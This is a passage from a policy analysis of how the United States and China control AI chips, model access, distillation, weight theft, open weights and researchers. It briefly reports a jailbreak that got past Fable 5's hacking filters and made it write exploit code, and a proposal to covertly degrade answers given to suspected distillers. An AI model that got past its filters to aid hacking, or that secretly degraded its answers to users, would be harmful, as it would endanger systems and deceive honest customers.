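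| Smuggled and rented together | Almost half in November 2026 (Grunewald) |
| Chinese-made and legally imported | The remainder, or just over half on Grunewald's estimate |

The smuggling figure comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The low end is based on indictments and press investigations, and Epoch says it equals about a quarter of the compute China had bought legally or made itself. This implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources, and adding the smuggling figure brings the total to 1.8 million. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total, including rented chips, at 2.8 million. If both are right, China rented about 1 million, and the shares were roughly 40 per cent domestic or legally bought, 25 per cent smuggled and 35 per cent rented. The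 two estimates are compatible, but ChinaTalk's range is wide, from 1.8 to 4.8 million.

The total has since grown. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report from ServerNews, cites a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The study puts China's compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about a million of them rented. It forecasts 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million rented.

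Rented chips matter more than their share suggests, because they come in large clusters of the newest models. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they supply a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced training. The November rule could therefore be the most important American control, if officials enforce it. Early signs of an effect appeared within weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* relays reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had postponed releases for lack of chips, and that data centres in Asia had spare capacity. Some customers may return once the data centres' operators have licences.

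### A government at odds with itself

Commerce issued the November rule, but the press release from BIS (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, faced accusations of stalling action against diversion. Commerce must now decide the licence applications under a rule it did not write.

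The Justice Department had already taken over the Megaspeed investigation from the Commerce Department. Grunewald recounts that this happened after Singapore detained the Megaspeed executive and Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce officials investigating the company to ask what was going on. Huang, who had resigned from Nvidia over the affair, returned a week after the November rule appeared, after Trump pressured the company's board.

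Trade policy conflicts with efforts to control compute. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist, the Entity List, to companies at least half owned by listed companies. Within two months it suspended the change until November 2026 because of trade talks with China. It added no one to the list in the first half of 2026. The government's 25 per cent share of H200 sales also gives it a financial interest in selling the chips that its security officials want to withhold.

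Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between trading the controls for Chinese concessions and enforcing them firmly, and predicts a path somewhere in between. That forecast seems right, but a middle path would make the controls harder both to enforce and to trade. Companies won't invest in checking their customers if they expect the next trade deal to remove the controls, and China has less reason to offer concessions for controls that Washington may drop anyway.

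Enforcement has been most visible against large, established firms. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for unlicensed shipments through South Korea, twice the value of the sales and the legal maximum. Under a penalty at that rate, a company that expects a 20 per cent profit on an illegal sale is better off obeying if the chance of having to pay exceeds about one in ten. A shell company can ignore the penalty if it will be dissolved before investigators reach it. BIS has asked Congress for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team.

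### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Huang has long argued that the restrictions help China build its own industry, which also suits Nvidia because it wants to sell there. Hugging Face, which has less at stake in chip sales, makes the same case in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Chinese companies that couldn't count on foreign chips put money and engineers into domestic ones, and some models now run, and even train, on chips from Huawei and Cambricon. Scarcity also pushed developers to make their models more efficient, and they published many of their methods, so other developers benefited too. On this view, countries that impose the controls give up a market and an important source of influence over China in return for delaying its progress.

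The evidence for this is mostly a correlation in time, as Hugging Face acknowledges. China was heavily subsidising chipmakers years before 2022, and its reluctance to buy H200s suggests that it would favour its own industry even if Washington sold freely, though the earlier controls may have taught Beijing not to rely on American supply. Still, cutting off the best foreign supplier probably helped domestic ones at least somewhat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in China, though its count excludes smuggled and rented chips.

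Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. After that, as Chinese memory production grows, the main constraint becomes the performance of Huawei's chips, which Epoch expects to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030 because Huawei can't use the densest manufacturing processes.

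If these forecasts hold, China will have far less compute this decade than open sales would have given it, even if the controls have doubled the growth of Chinese chipmaking. The forecasts also suggest that controls on memory and equipment have a longer-lasting effect than controls on finished chips, since a smuggled chip adds only its own computing power while a working memory industry adds more every year. But forecasts about Chinese industry have been wrong before. Huawei said in autumn 2026 that its next training chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, which takes time and engineering but gets easier for companies that follow. Once China can supply itself, Washington can no longer limit Chinese AI by refusing to sell, so American officials are using up an advantage they may not have in the 2030s.

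### Tracking chips after they are sold

Export officials usually don't know where a chip goes after it reaches its first buyer. Several proposals would change that, starting with a register of who owns each chip. Barnett expects governments to find it much easier to track new chips, which are made at a few factories, than to locate those already in circulation, particularly smuggled ones, which may have no formal records. States may also refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military data centres.

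A chip could also report its location. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has spent at most five milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that can report a chip's location.

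Location checks would make smuggling riskier and would cost little if the chip already has a secure key. They would not prevent renting, because a rented chip in Johor is at its declared location. To control renting, a government would need to know who is using the chip or what it is computing, which is far more intrusive. Barnett warns that states may find ways to subvert such monitoring, or may not trust it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, including possible tracking functions, which Nvidia denied building in. A mandatory tracker would give buyers more reason to choose Huawei.

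Members of Congress have drafted bills on several of these points. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have a way to verify their location within 180 days of becoming law, and would require exporters to tell BIS when they learn that a chip has been diverted. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give Commerce explicit power over remote use of controlled technology. The November rule reaches remote use only indirectly, through the export or transfer of the chip, so a statute would make the control easier to defend if a data centre sued. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved, also in January 2026, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. That would make it harder for a president to trade the controls away. Any of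 these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

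## Controlling trained models: access, open weights and distillation

A state that can't get enough chips to train a frontier model may still be able to use one that somebody else has trained. It can pay for access over the internet, train its own model on that model's answers (distillation), steal the weights, or download them if the developer has published them.

| Route | What the other state gets | What a government can do | Can anyone reverse it? |
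|---|---|---|---|
| **Paid access** | Answers, for as long as the account works | Require a licence, or order the company to cut users off | Yes, within hours, though users keep the answers they already have |
| **Distillation** | Part of the model's skill | Help companies detect it and punish those who do it | No, but blocking further questions limits further gains |
| **Theft of weights** | The whole model | Help companies to protect the weights and catch spies | No, though the stolen model goes out of date |
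| **Open release** | The whole model, along with everyone else | Stop its own developers from publishing | No, a ban affects only later models |

### The June 2026 directive

The United States tried to control paid access in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners that defend computer networks. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has filters that block most hacking requests. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way past some of the filters. They got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

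At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

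The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

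If Anthropic's tests were right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did not deny China any capability that the reported jailbreak could provide. Officials may reasonably have feared a broader jailbreak that could have given anyone with an account access to the abilities of Mythos 5, but that risk was a reason to withdraw Fable 5 from Americans too.

The dispute was also political. Earlier in the year, the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS later told Congress the June controls had not gone through an interagency review, which he said the law did not require.

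Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it without a licence. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners approved by the government. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

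In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on how it releases models, and to report malicious activity. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to some future models. Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and provided for no hearing or appeal. Ten days before the June letter, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

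### Whether using a model counts as an export

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on its outputs and on access to it. Weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But paying users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign staff, including some who might be needed to fix a jailbreak. American export law might also cover outputs, since it applies to information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer could help someone build a cyber weapon.

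Remote access to models is harder to regulate under existing export law than open weights or distillation. Companies have read BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 as meaning that remote use of software is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also argues that Congress's consideration of a bill to give BIS power over remote access suggests that the bureau does not already have it.

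The government could argue that access amounts to export because users can distil the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. Under American rules, giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States is not treated as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously recover its source code. The comparison is helpful but not decisive, because distillation has become an industrial process. Still, concern about distillation would justify limits on bulk users much more easily than a ban on a Canadian who asks a few questions a day. An American company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

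### What the case showed about nationality

Cloud providers know little about who is using their services. Customers typically sign up with an email address, and a VPN can disguise their location. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that the directive also did nothing to prevent Americans from passing answers to foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that companies that have built the model into their sales software or coding tools may have to work out which foreign employees and contractors can reach it indirectly.

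Some of this difficulty came from the deadline. With several months, Anthropic could have asked users of its strongest models for passports, as banks do with new customers. But that would have deterred many honest users, and the resellers who already run thousands of fraudulent accounts would have started buying or borrowing identities.

Nationality is also a poor guide to risk. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order applied equally to British hospitals and foreign engineers in San Francisco. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American working for Chinese intelligence could have kept using the models.

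The arrangement of 26 June was more workable because it named organisations and made no distinction among their staff. Officials can vet a hundred institutions, each of which knows its own employees, but not hundreds of millions of individuals. Approving organisations therefore suits a restricted release better than a consumer product. Officials still have to decide which foreign organisations to trust. Semafor reports that Washington had objected to an earlier Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, as too closely linked to China.

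The shutdown led European officials to complain about depending on decisions in Washington, and R Street called it an advertisement for countries to build their own AI.

### How distillation works

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word, and then chooses one. A developer that owns the stronger model, the "teacher", can train a smaller "student" to reproduce all those probabilities. An outsider usually sees only the words the teacher chose, so it trains the student on the teacher's answers as it would on any other text, making those words more likely. This training reduces −Σ log *p*(*w*), where *p*(*w*) is the probability the student gives to each word *w* of the teacher's answer, given the question and the words before it.

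A teacher model's reasoning is more useful than its final answer because it shows the student model a method. American companies often hide this reasoning, so distillers ask the model to reconstruct it for an answer it has already given. Distillers can also use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts, as DeepSeek did with Claude, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

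Distillation can use small amounts of data. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, describes a Chinese project in which university researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages for training one of Alibaba's models.

Commercial campaigns are much larger. Defense One (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. If each answer contained 2,000 tokens, the three companies would have collected 32 billion tokens, at a cost of about $480,000 if they paid $15 per million, a typical price for a mid-range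 Claude model in 2025.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in the first stage alone, more than 450 times as many. Distillation on this scale therefore can't replace that stage, which uses the most computing power. It helps with the later stages, where a few billion well-chosen tokens can teach a model to reason, write code or use software tools.

### Why access limits only partly stop it

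The main American developers already refuse to serve users in China. Chinese developers get around this through resellers known as "transfer stations", which sell access to American models well below the official price. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

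Developers now use software to look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance or many accounts with similar payment details. In September 2026 American security agencies suggested going further and giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objects that innocent customers would have no way of knowing their answers had been made worse.

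Even a good detector could wrongly flag many honest customers. Suppose a company has 24 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 99 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 23,760 distillers and 23,976 honest customers. A bank or a laboratory running a large test is especially likely to look like a distiller.

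Companies could counter distillation better by sharing information, since a distiller banned by one can move to another. In April 2026, the White House promised to help them do so. But competition law makes their lawyers cautious about exchanging information with rivals. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) recommends official guidance stating that sharing narrow security information is lawful.

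Even perfect cooperation would not by itself prevent distillation, because answers that are useful enough to sell can usually be used to train another model. Companies can make distillation slower and more expensive, but to prevent it they would have to restrict the model to customers they trust, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and give up most of the revenue.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

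On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The six companies had allegedly taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They believed the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them.

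In July, China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, saying in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that such accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry responded to the September advisory in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), where it called distillation a neutral method that developers use worldwide and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it.

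The ministry is right that distillation is common and generally legal. But the American complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service. The ministry did not answer that complaint directly, beyond calling the companies' geographical restrictions unfair. Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. Reuters found that at talks in Chengdu in July, they told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

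It is less clear how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular company.

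The dates in the advisory weaken its strongest claims. The agencies called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But V3 came out in December 2024, before GPT-5, Grok 4 and every Claude model that SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists as a DeepSeek target. Those models could have improved only later versions of V3, so the objection to the original figure has to rest on older models, such as those in the GPT-4 family.

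The agencies also say that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July. Fable 5 had been available for three days in June and about two weeks in July. That is long enough to collect answers for a last round of training, especially for a company that had prepared its accounts in advance, but Fable 5 can't account for most of what Kimi K3 can do. (Moonshot allegedly distilled 17 other American models too.)

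Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported Michael Kratsios' argument that companies that rely on distillation will struggle as detection improves. This prediction could test the American view. If the developers block most distillation and the Chinese companies fall further behind, distillation probably mattered a great deal. If the gap stays about the same, the two people who spoke to Reuters were closer to the truth. However, changes in chip supply would make the result hard to interpret.

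Governments can also punish distillers. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee approved in April 2026, would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible. The executive branch would then have to publish their names and consider adding them to the Entity List, and it could also freeze their assets. Just Security proposes starting with the Entity List and moving to wider sanctions only if the companies keep distilling. But Chinese companies added to the list have set up new subsidiaries within weeks, and China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, as it has before. Sanctions on the resellers seem more promising, since distillers depend on them and resellers have less political protection than a national champion like Alibaba. Resellers outside China would be easier to reach, with help from the governments of the countries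 where they operate.

### Stealing the weights

Theft gives a state much more than distillation does, because the thief gets the complete model and can remove its safeguards. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. Their report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, set out five levels of security according to the attackers that each should stop:

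- **Level 1.** Amateurs.
- **Level 2.** Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt.
- **Level 3.** Criminal syndicates and insiders.
- **Level 4.** Routine operations by the most capable states.
- **Level 5.** The top-priority operations of those states.

Only the two highest security levels would reliably keep a frontier model from a state such as China or Russia. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach Level 5, and that reaching it would take years of research and help from national security agencies.

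Companies have aimed lower. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its security to stop criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. This was roughly RAND's third level. Companies have probably improved since, but outsiders have little evidence of this because describing defences in detail also helps attackers.

Anthropic's measures included a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief with a connection of one gigabit a second could copy it in a little over two hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the same theft takes more than nine days, which gives security staff a much better chance of noticing, though the limit doesn't stop an insider from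 carrying the weights out on a disk.

Governments have good reasons to help companies protect their models, since they know more than companies do about foreign spies. In June 2026 Trump ordered American military and intelligence agencies to help protect frontier models from foreign theft, as reported in The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Stronger security limits how many researchers can access the weights and slows their work, so a company in a close race will be tempted to do less than its government would like.

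A leak can quickly make restricted model weights public. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown notices, but too many people already had copies for the notices to stop the spread.

### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Publishing weights lets Chinese companies win customers who would not trust them with their data. A German manufacturer may not want to send its designs to a server in Hangzhou, but it can run a downloaded model on its own machines. The customer also supplies the chips, which helps a developer that is short of them. Programmers abroad build tools around the model and find improvements that the developer can use. Beijing encourages open release and presents it to developing countries as an alternative to American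 control.

Publishing model weights also extends the reach of distillation. A Chinese company can distill an American model that is closed to most of the world, then publish the resulting model. A third state can download it and gain some of the American model's skills without contacting the American company and without the filters that company built.

The commitment to openness has limits. Alibaba kept its largest models, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, closed in 2025 while it published smaller ones. MacCarthy saw China moving towards closing its most capable models on security grounds. Companies with leading models also have a commercial reason to close them, because they can charge more for access if nobody else can run the models. But openness still suits companies trying to catch up, so if the leaders close their models, a smaller rival may publish a slightly weaker one.

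### Proposals to restrict Chinese open models

Critics in Washington worry that widely used Chinese models will spread censorship and hidden security flaws, and make other countries dependent on China. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies, with some exceptions. A broader bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban imports of AI technology from China. Full sanctions on Chinese developers could have a similar effect, since American companies have built products on their models.

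The narrow ban is reasonable, because a government should be careful about the software it uses for sensitive work. A general ban would be hard to enforce against a file that anyone can copy, and hard to defend in court. The main American sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. It is unclear whether model weights would qualify for the exemption.

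Neither kind of ban would do much to prevent proliferation. If American companies stopped using Alibaba's models, Iran and Brazil could still download them. A ban might reduce Chinese developers' incentive to publish models by shrinking their market, but China's strategy depends at least as much on customers elsewhere.

There is a strong case for not restricting open models. They let universities and small companies study and adapt AI without a large company's permission, and they put downward pressure on prices. Nearly 200 American start-ups urged their government not to cut off Chinese open models, according to the Chinese ministry, which favours the argument but did not originate it. Researchers can also examine an open model's weights for hidden behaviour, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. In June 2026, a hospital or bank running a downloaded model did not have to worry about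 a letter to Anthropic. This may be the most persuasive argument for governments that fear being cut off.

The usual test for restricting an open model is how much danger it adds beyond that of other available tools. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence of added danger to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. This approach was sensible for the models of 2024, but it is less reassuring for a model that could find serious flaws in the software of banks and power companies, because nobody can withdraw released weights if the danger turns out to be greater than expected.

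A developer could sell access to such a model for several months before publishing its weights, so that testers can look for dangerous abilities and software companies can fix the flaws the model finds in their products. The delay would keep most of the benefits of openness, and other states would still get the model later. But a developer that waits risks losing users to one that doesn't, so a government would probably have to impose the delay on all the developers in its country. Only the Chinese government can do that for the developers of models such as Kimi and Qwen.

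## Controlling talent and know-how

A state that steals or downloads a model's weights still has to learn how to train the next one. Much of that knowledge is tacit: people gain it through practice and can't fully write it down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins described British laboratories' attempts to copy a new type of laser from Canada. None of them got one working from the published papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one.

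Large training runs depend on hands-on experience. When Meta trained its biggest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults stopped the job 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Engineers learn to tell a broken chip from a flaw in the code by dealing with hundreds of such failures. Researchers also learn which ideas to drop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that, according to practitioners, many methods that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones. Someone who has watched fifty ideas fail at scale can therefore save a new employer from testing them again.

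Governments can't control such people the way they control chips. A researcher has a right to resign, emigrate or answer a friend's question over dinner. California, home to most of the leading American AI companies, doesn't enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret theft is much harder to prove when an employee remembers the information than when they copy files. In January 2026, for example, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI supercomputers while working with Chinese firms.

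### Where leading researchers train and work

The best public data come from NeurIPS, a large annual AI conference. MacroPolo, a now-closed think tank, traced the education and employers of authors at the 2019 and 2022 meetings. The Economist applied the same method to the December 2025 meeting, using a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. Both used the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to where that person came from.

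| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
| Work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Work at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Work in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | About a third | 58% | 68% |

China now trains most of its own researchers. If half of all authors took their first degree in China and 68 per cent of those work there, this group makes up 34 per cent of all authors, so roughly nine in ten authors at Chinese institutions started at a Chinese university. The United States relies much more on researchers from abroad. About 35 per cent of authors at American institutions took their first degree in China, and the same share took theirs in the United States.

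Conference papers are an imperfect measure of who can build a frontier model, because Chinese academics need them for promotion and many of the best American researchers work for companies that publish little. The Economist found that 15 per cent of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, a group that included designers and managers, had a degree from a Chinese institution. But the conference figures are unlikely to be a quirk of one sample. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) puts the American share of papers at a global AI conference at about 32 per cent, and the combined share of mainland China and Hong Kong at more than half.

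DeepSeek shows that a team trained mostly in China can build advanced AI models. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution looked at the 356 researchers named on the company's seven main papers up to April 2026. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 (53.5 per cent) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to the R1 model had a foreign degree. The Hoover figure is lower partly because it covers more people, and perhaps because even a short post abroad counts as a foreign affiliation.

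Johnston and Zegart also report that 70.3 per cent of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is weak evidence of whether the United States can keep the people it trains, because researchers who stayed in America were unlikely to write papers for DeepSeek. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) provides a better test because it tracks people who were already working in the United States. Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions, 87 were still at American institutions six years later, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere.

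### Visas and recruitment

The ten who went to China included Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. One departure can therefore matter more than an average suggests. Still, refusing visas to students who might become rivals would deprive American laboratories of far more people than it would deny to China. According to Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech and what the US is overlooking*, temporary visa holders receive 59 per cent of American computer science doctorates.

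Suspicion also drives people away, even without a formal ban. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China. Meanwhile, China's Qiming Plan offers returning scientists salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a foreign graduate degree, the share who had returned home rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. Companies also recruit, and Yao Shunyu, a leading OpenAI researcher, became chief AI scientist at Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

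In the 1950s, the United States lost the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen to China after treating him as a security risk. Qian had come from China in 1935, earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the army withdrew his security clearance over alleged membership of the Communist Party, which he denied. When he tried to go home, officials seized his papers and then confined him to the Los Angeles area for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in September 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in China, and soon became head of China's new missile research institute. China tested a nuclear warhead on one of its own missiles in 1966 and launched a satellite in 1970.

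China would probably have built missiles without Qian, since the Soviet Union supplied rockets and advisers until 1960. Still, the United States lost one of its best rocket engineers, and he was still useful to China after the five-year delay. Knowledge of particular AI methods goes out of date faster than knowledge of rocketry did in the 1950s, because the computing power needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year. But much of Qian's value to Beijing was his ability to organise a large technical programme, and that skill probably stays useful for as long now as it did then.

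### Deemed exports

American law treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as a "deemed export", even when both people are in the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, the technology counts as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a Beijing-born engineer who has become Canadian counts as Canadian. The rule exempts permanent residents of the United States, refugees and people with asylum. It therefore applies mainly to recent arrivals and doesn't cover settled researchers who might later accept a job in China.

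According to Mondaq's *New Guidance For Foreign Employee Export License Applications*, an employer that needs an export licence for a foreign worker must give the government details of the worker's passport, visa, education, job history and any military service, along with a precise description of the technology and the worker's duties. The employer must also obey laws against discrimination by citizenship or national origin. Mondaq's *Understanding How U.S. Export Controls Affect Manufacturers' Hiring Practices* advises employers to keep export checks separate from the check on a recruit's right to work.

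For AI, the government has mostly chosen not to use this power. As of June 2026, eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* exempts deemed exports from its licence requirements for advanced chips and the technology behind them. A Chinese engineer at an American company could therefore help design a chip that the company would need a licence to sell to China. Another control, on technology for the newest kind of transistor, is stricter with people from China and some other countries. The Biden administration's control on model weights, now repealed, exempted permanent staff of companies from approved countries. The June 2026 directive was a brief exception, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

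Removing the exemptions would close an apparent gap but would probably do more harm than good. Companies would have to seek permission for many of their best researchers or move them to other work. Some of those researchers would leave for competitors abroad, taking with them the knowledge the rule was meant to protect.

### China's limits on travel

China is restricting its researchers' movements more directly. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, executives and researchers at private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, regardless of seniority, according to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. By September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives,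 even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

Article 4 of a State Council (2026) order, in force since 15 September, also lets officials stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that could endanger industrial or technological security. Other exit bans in the article last between six months and three years, but this one has no stated limit. Officials needn't tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* points out that the order does not directly restrict researchers' travel, and the immigration authority told Global Times (2026) that it would not restrict normal activities.

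Chinese officials' fear of losing people grew after Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the deal and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during its investigation. The restrictions may well keep some senior people in the country, but they also give talented students a reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict. A Chinese researcher in California must now consider that taking a job in Hangzhou could make it hard to leave China again, which makes the salaries and grants China offers to bring people back less attractive.

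### Secret methods and limits on publication

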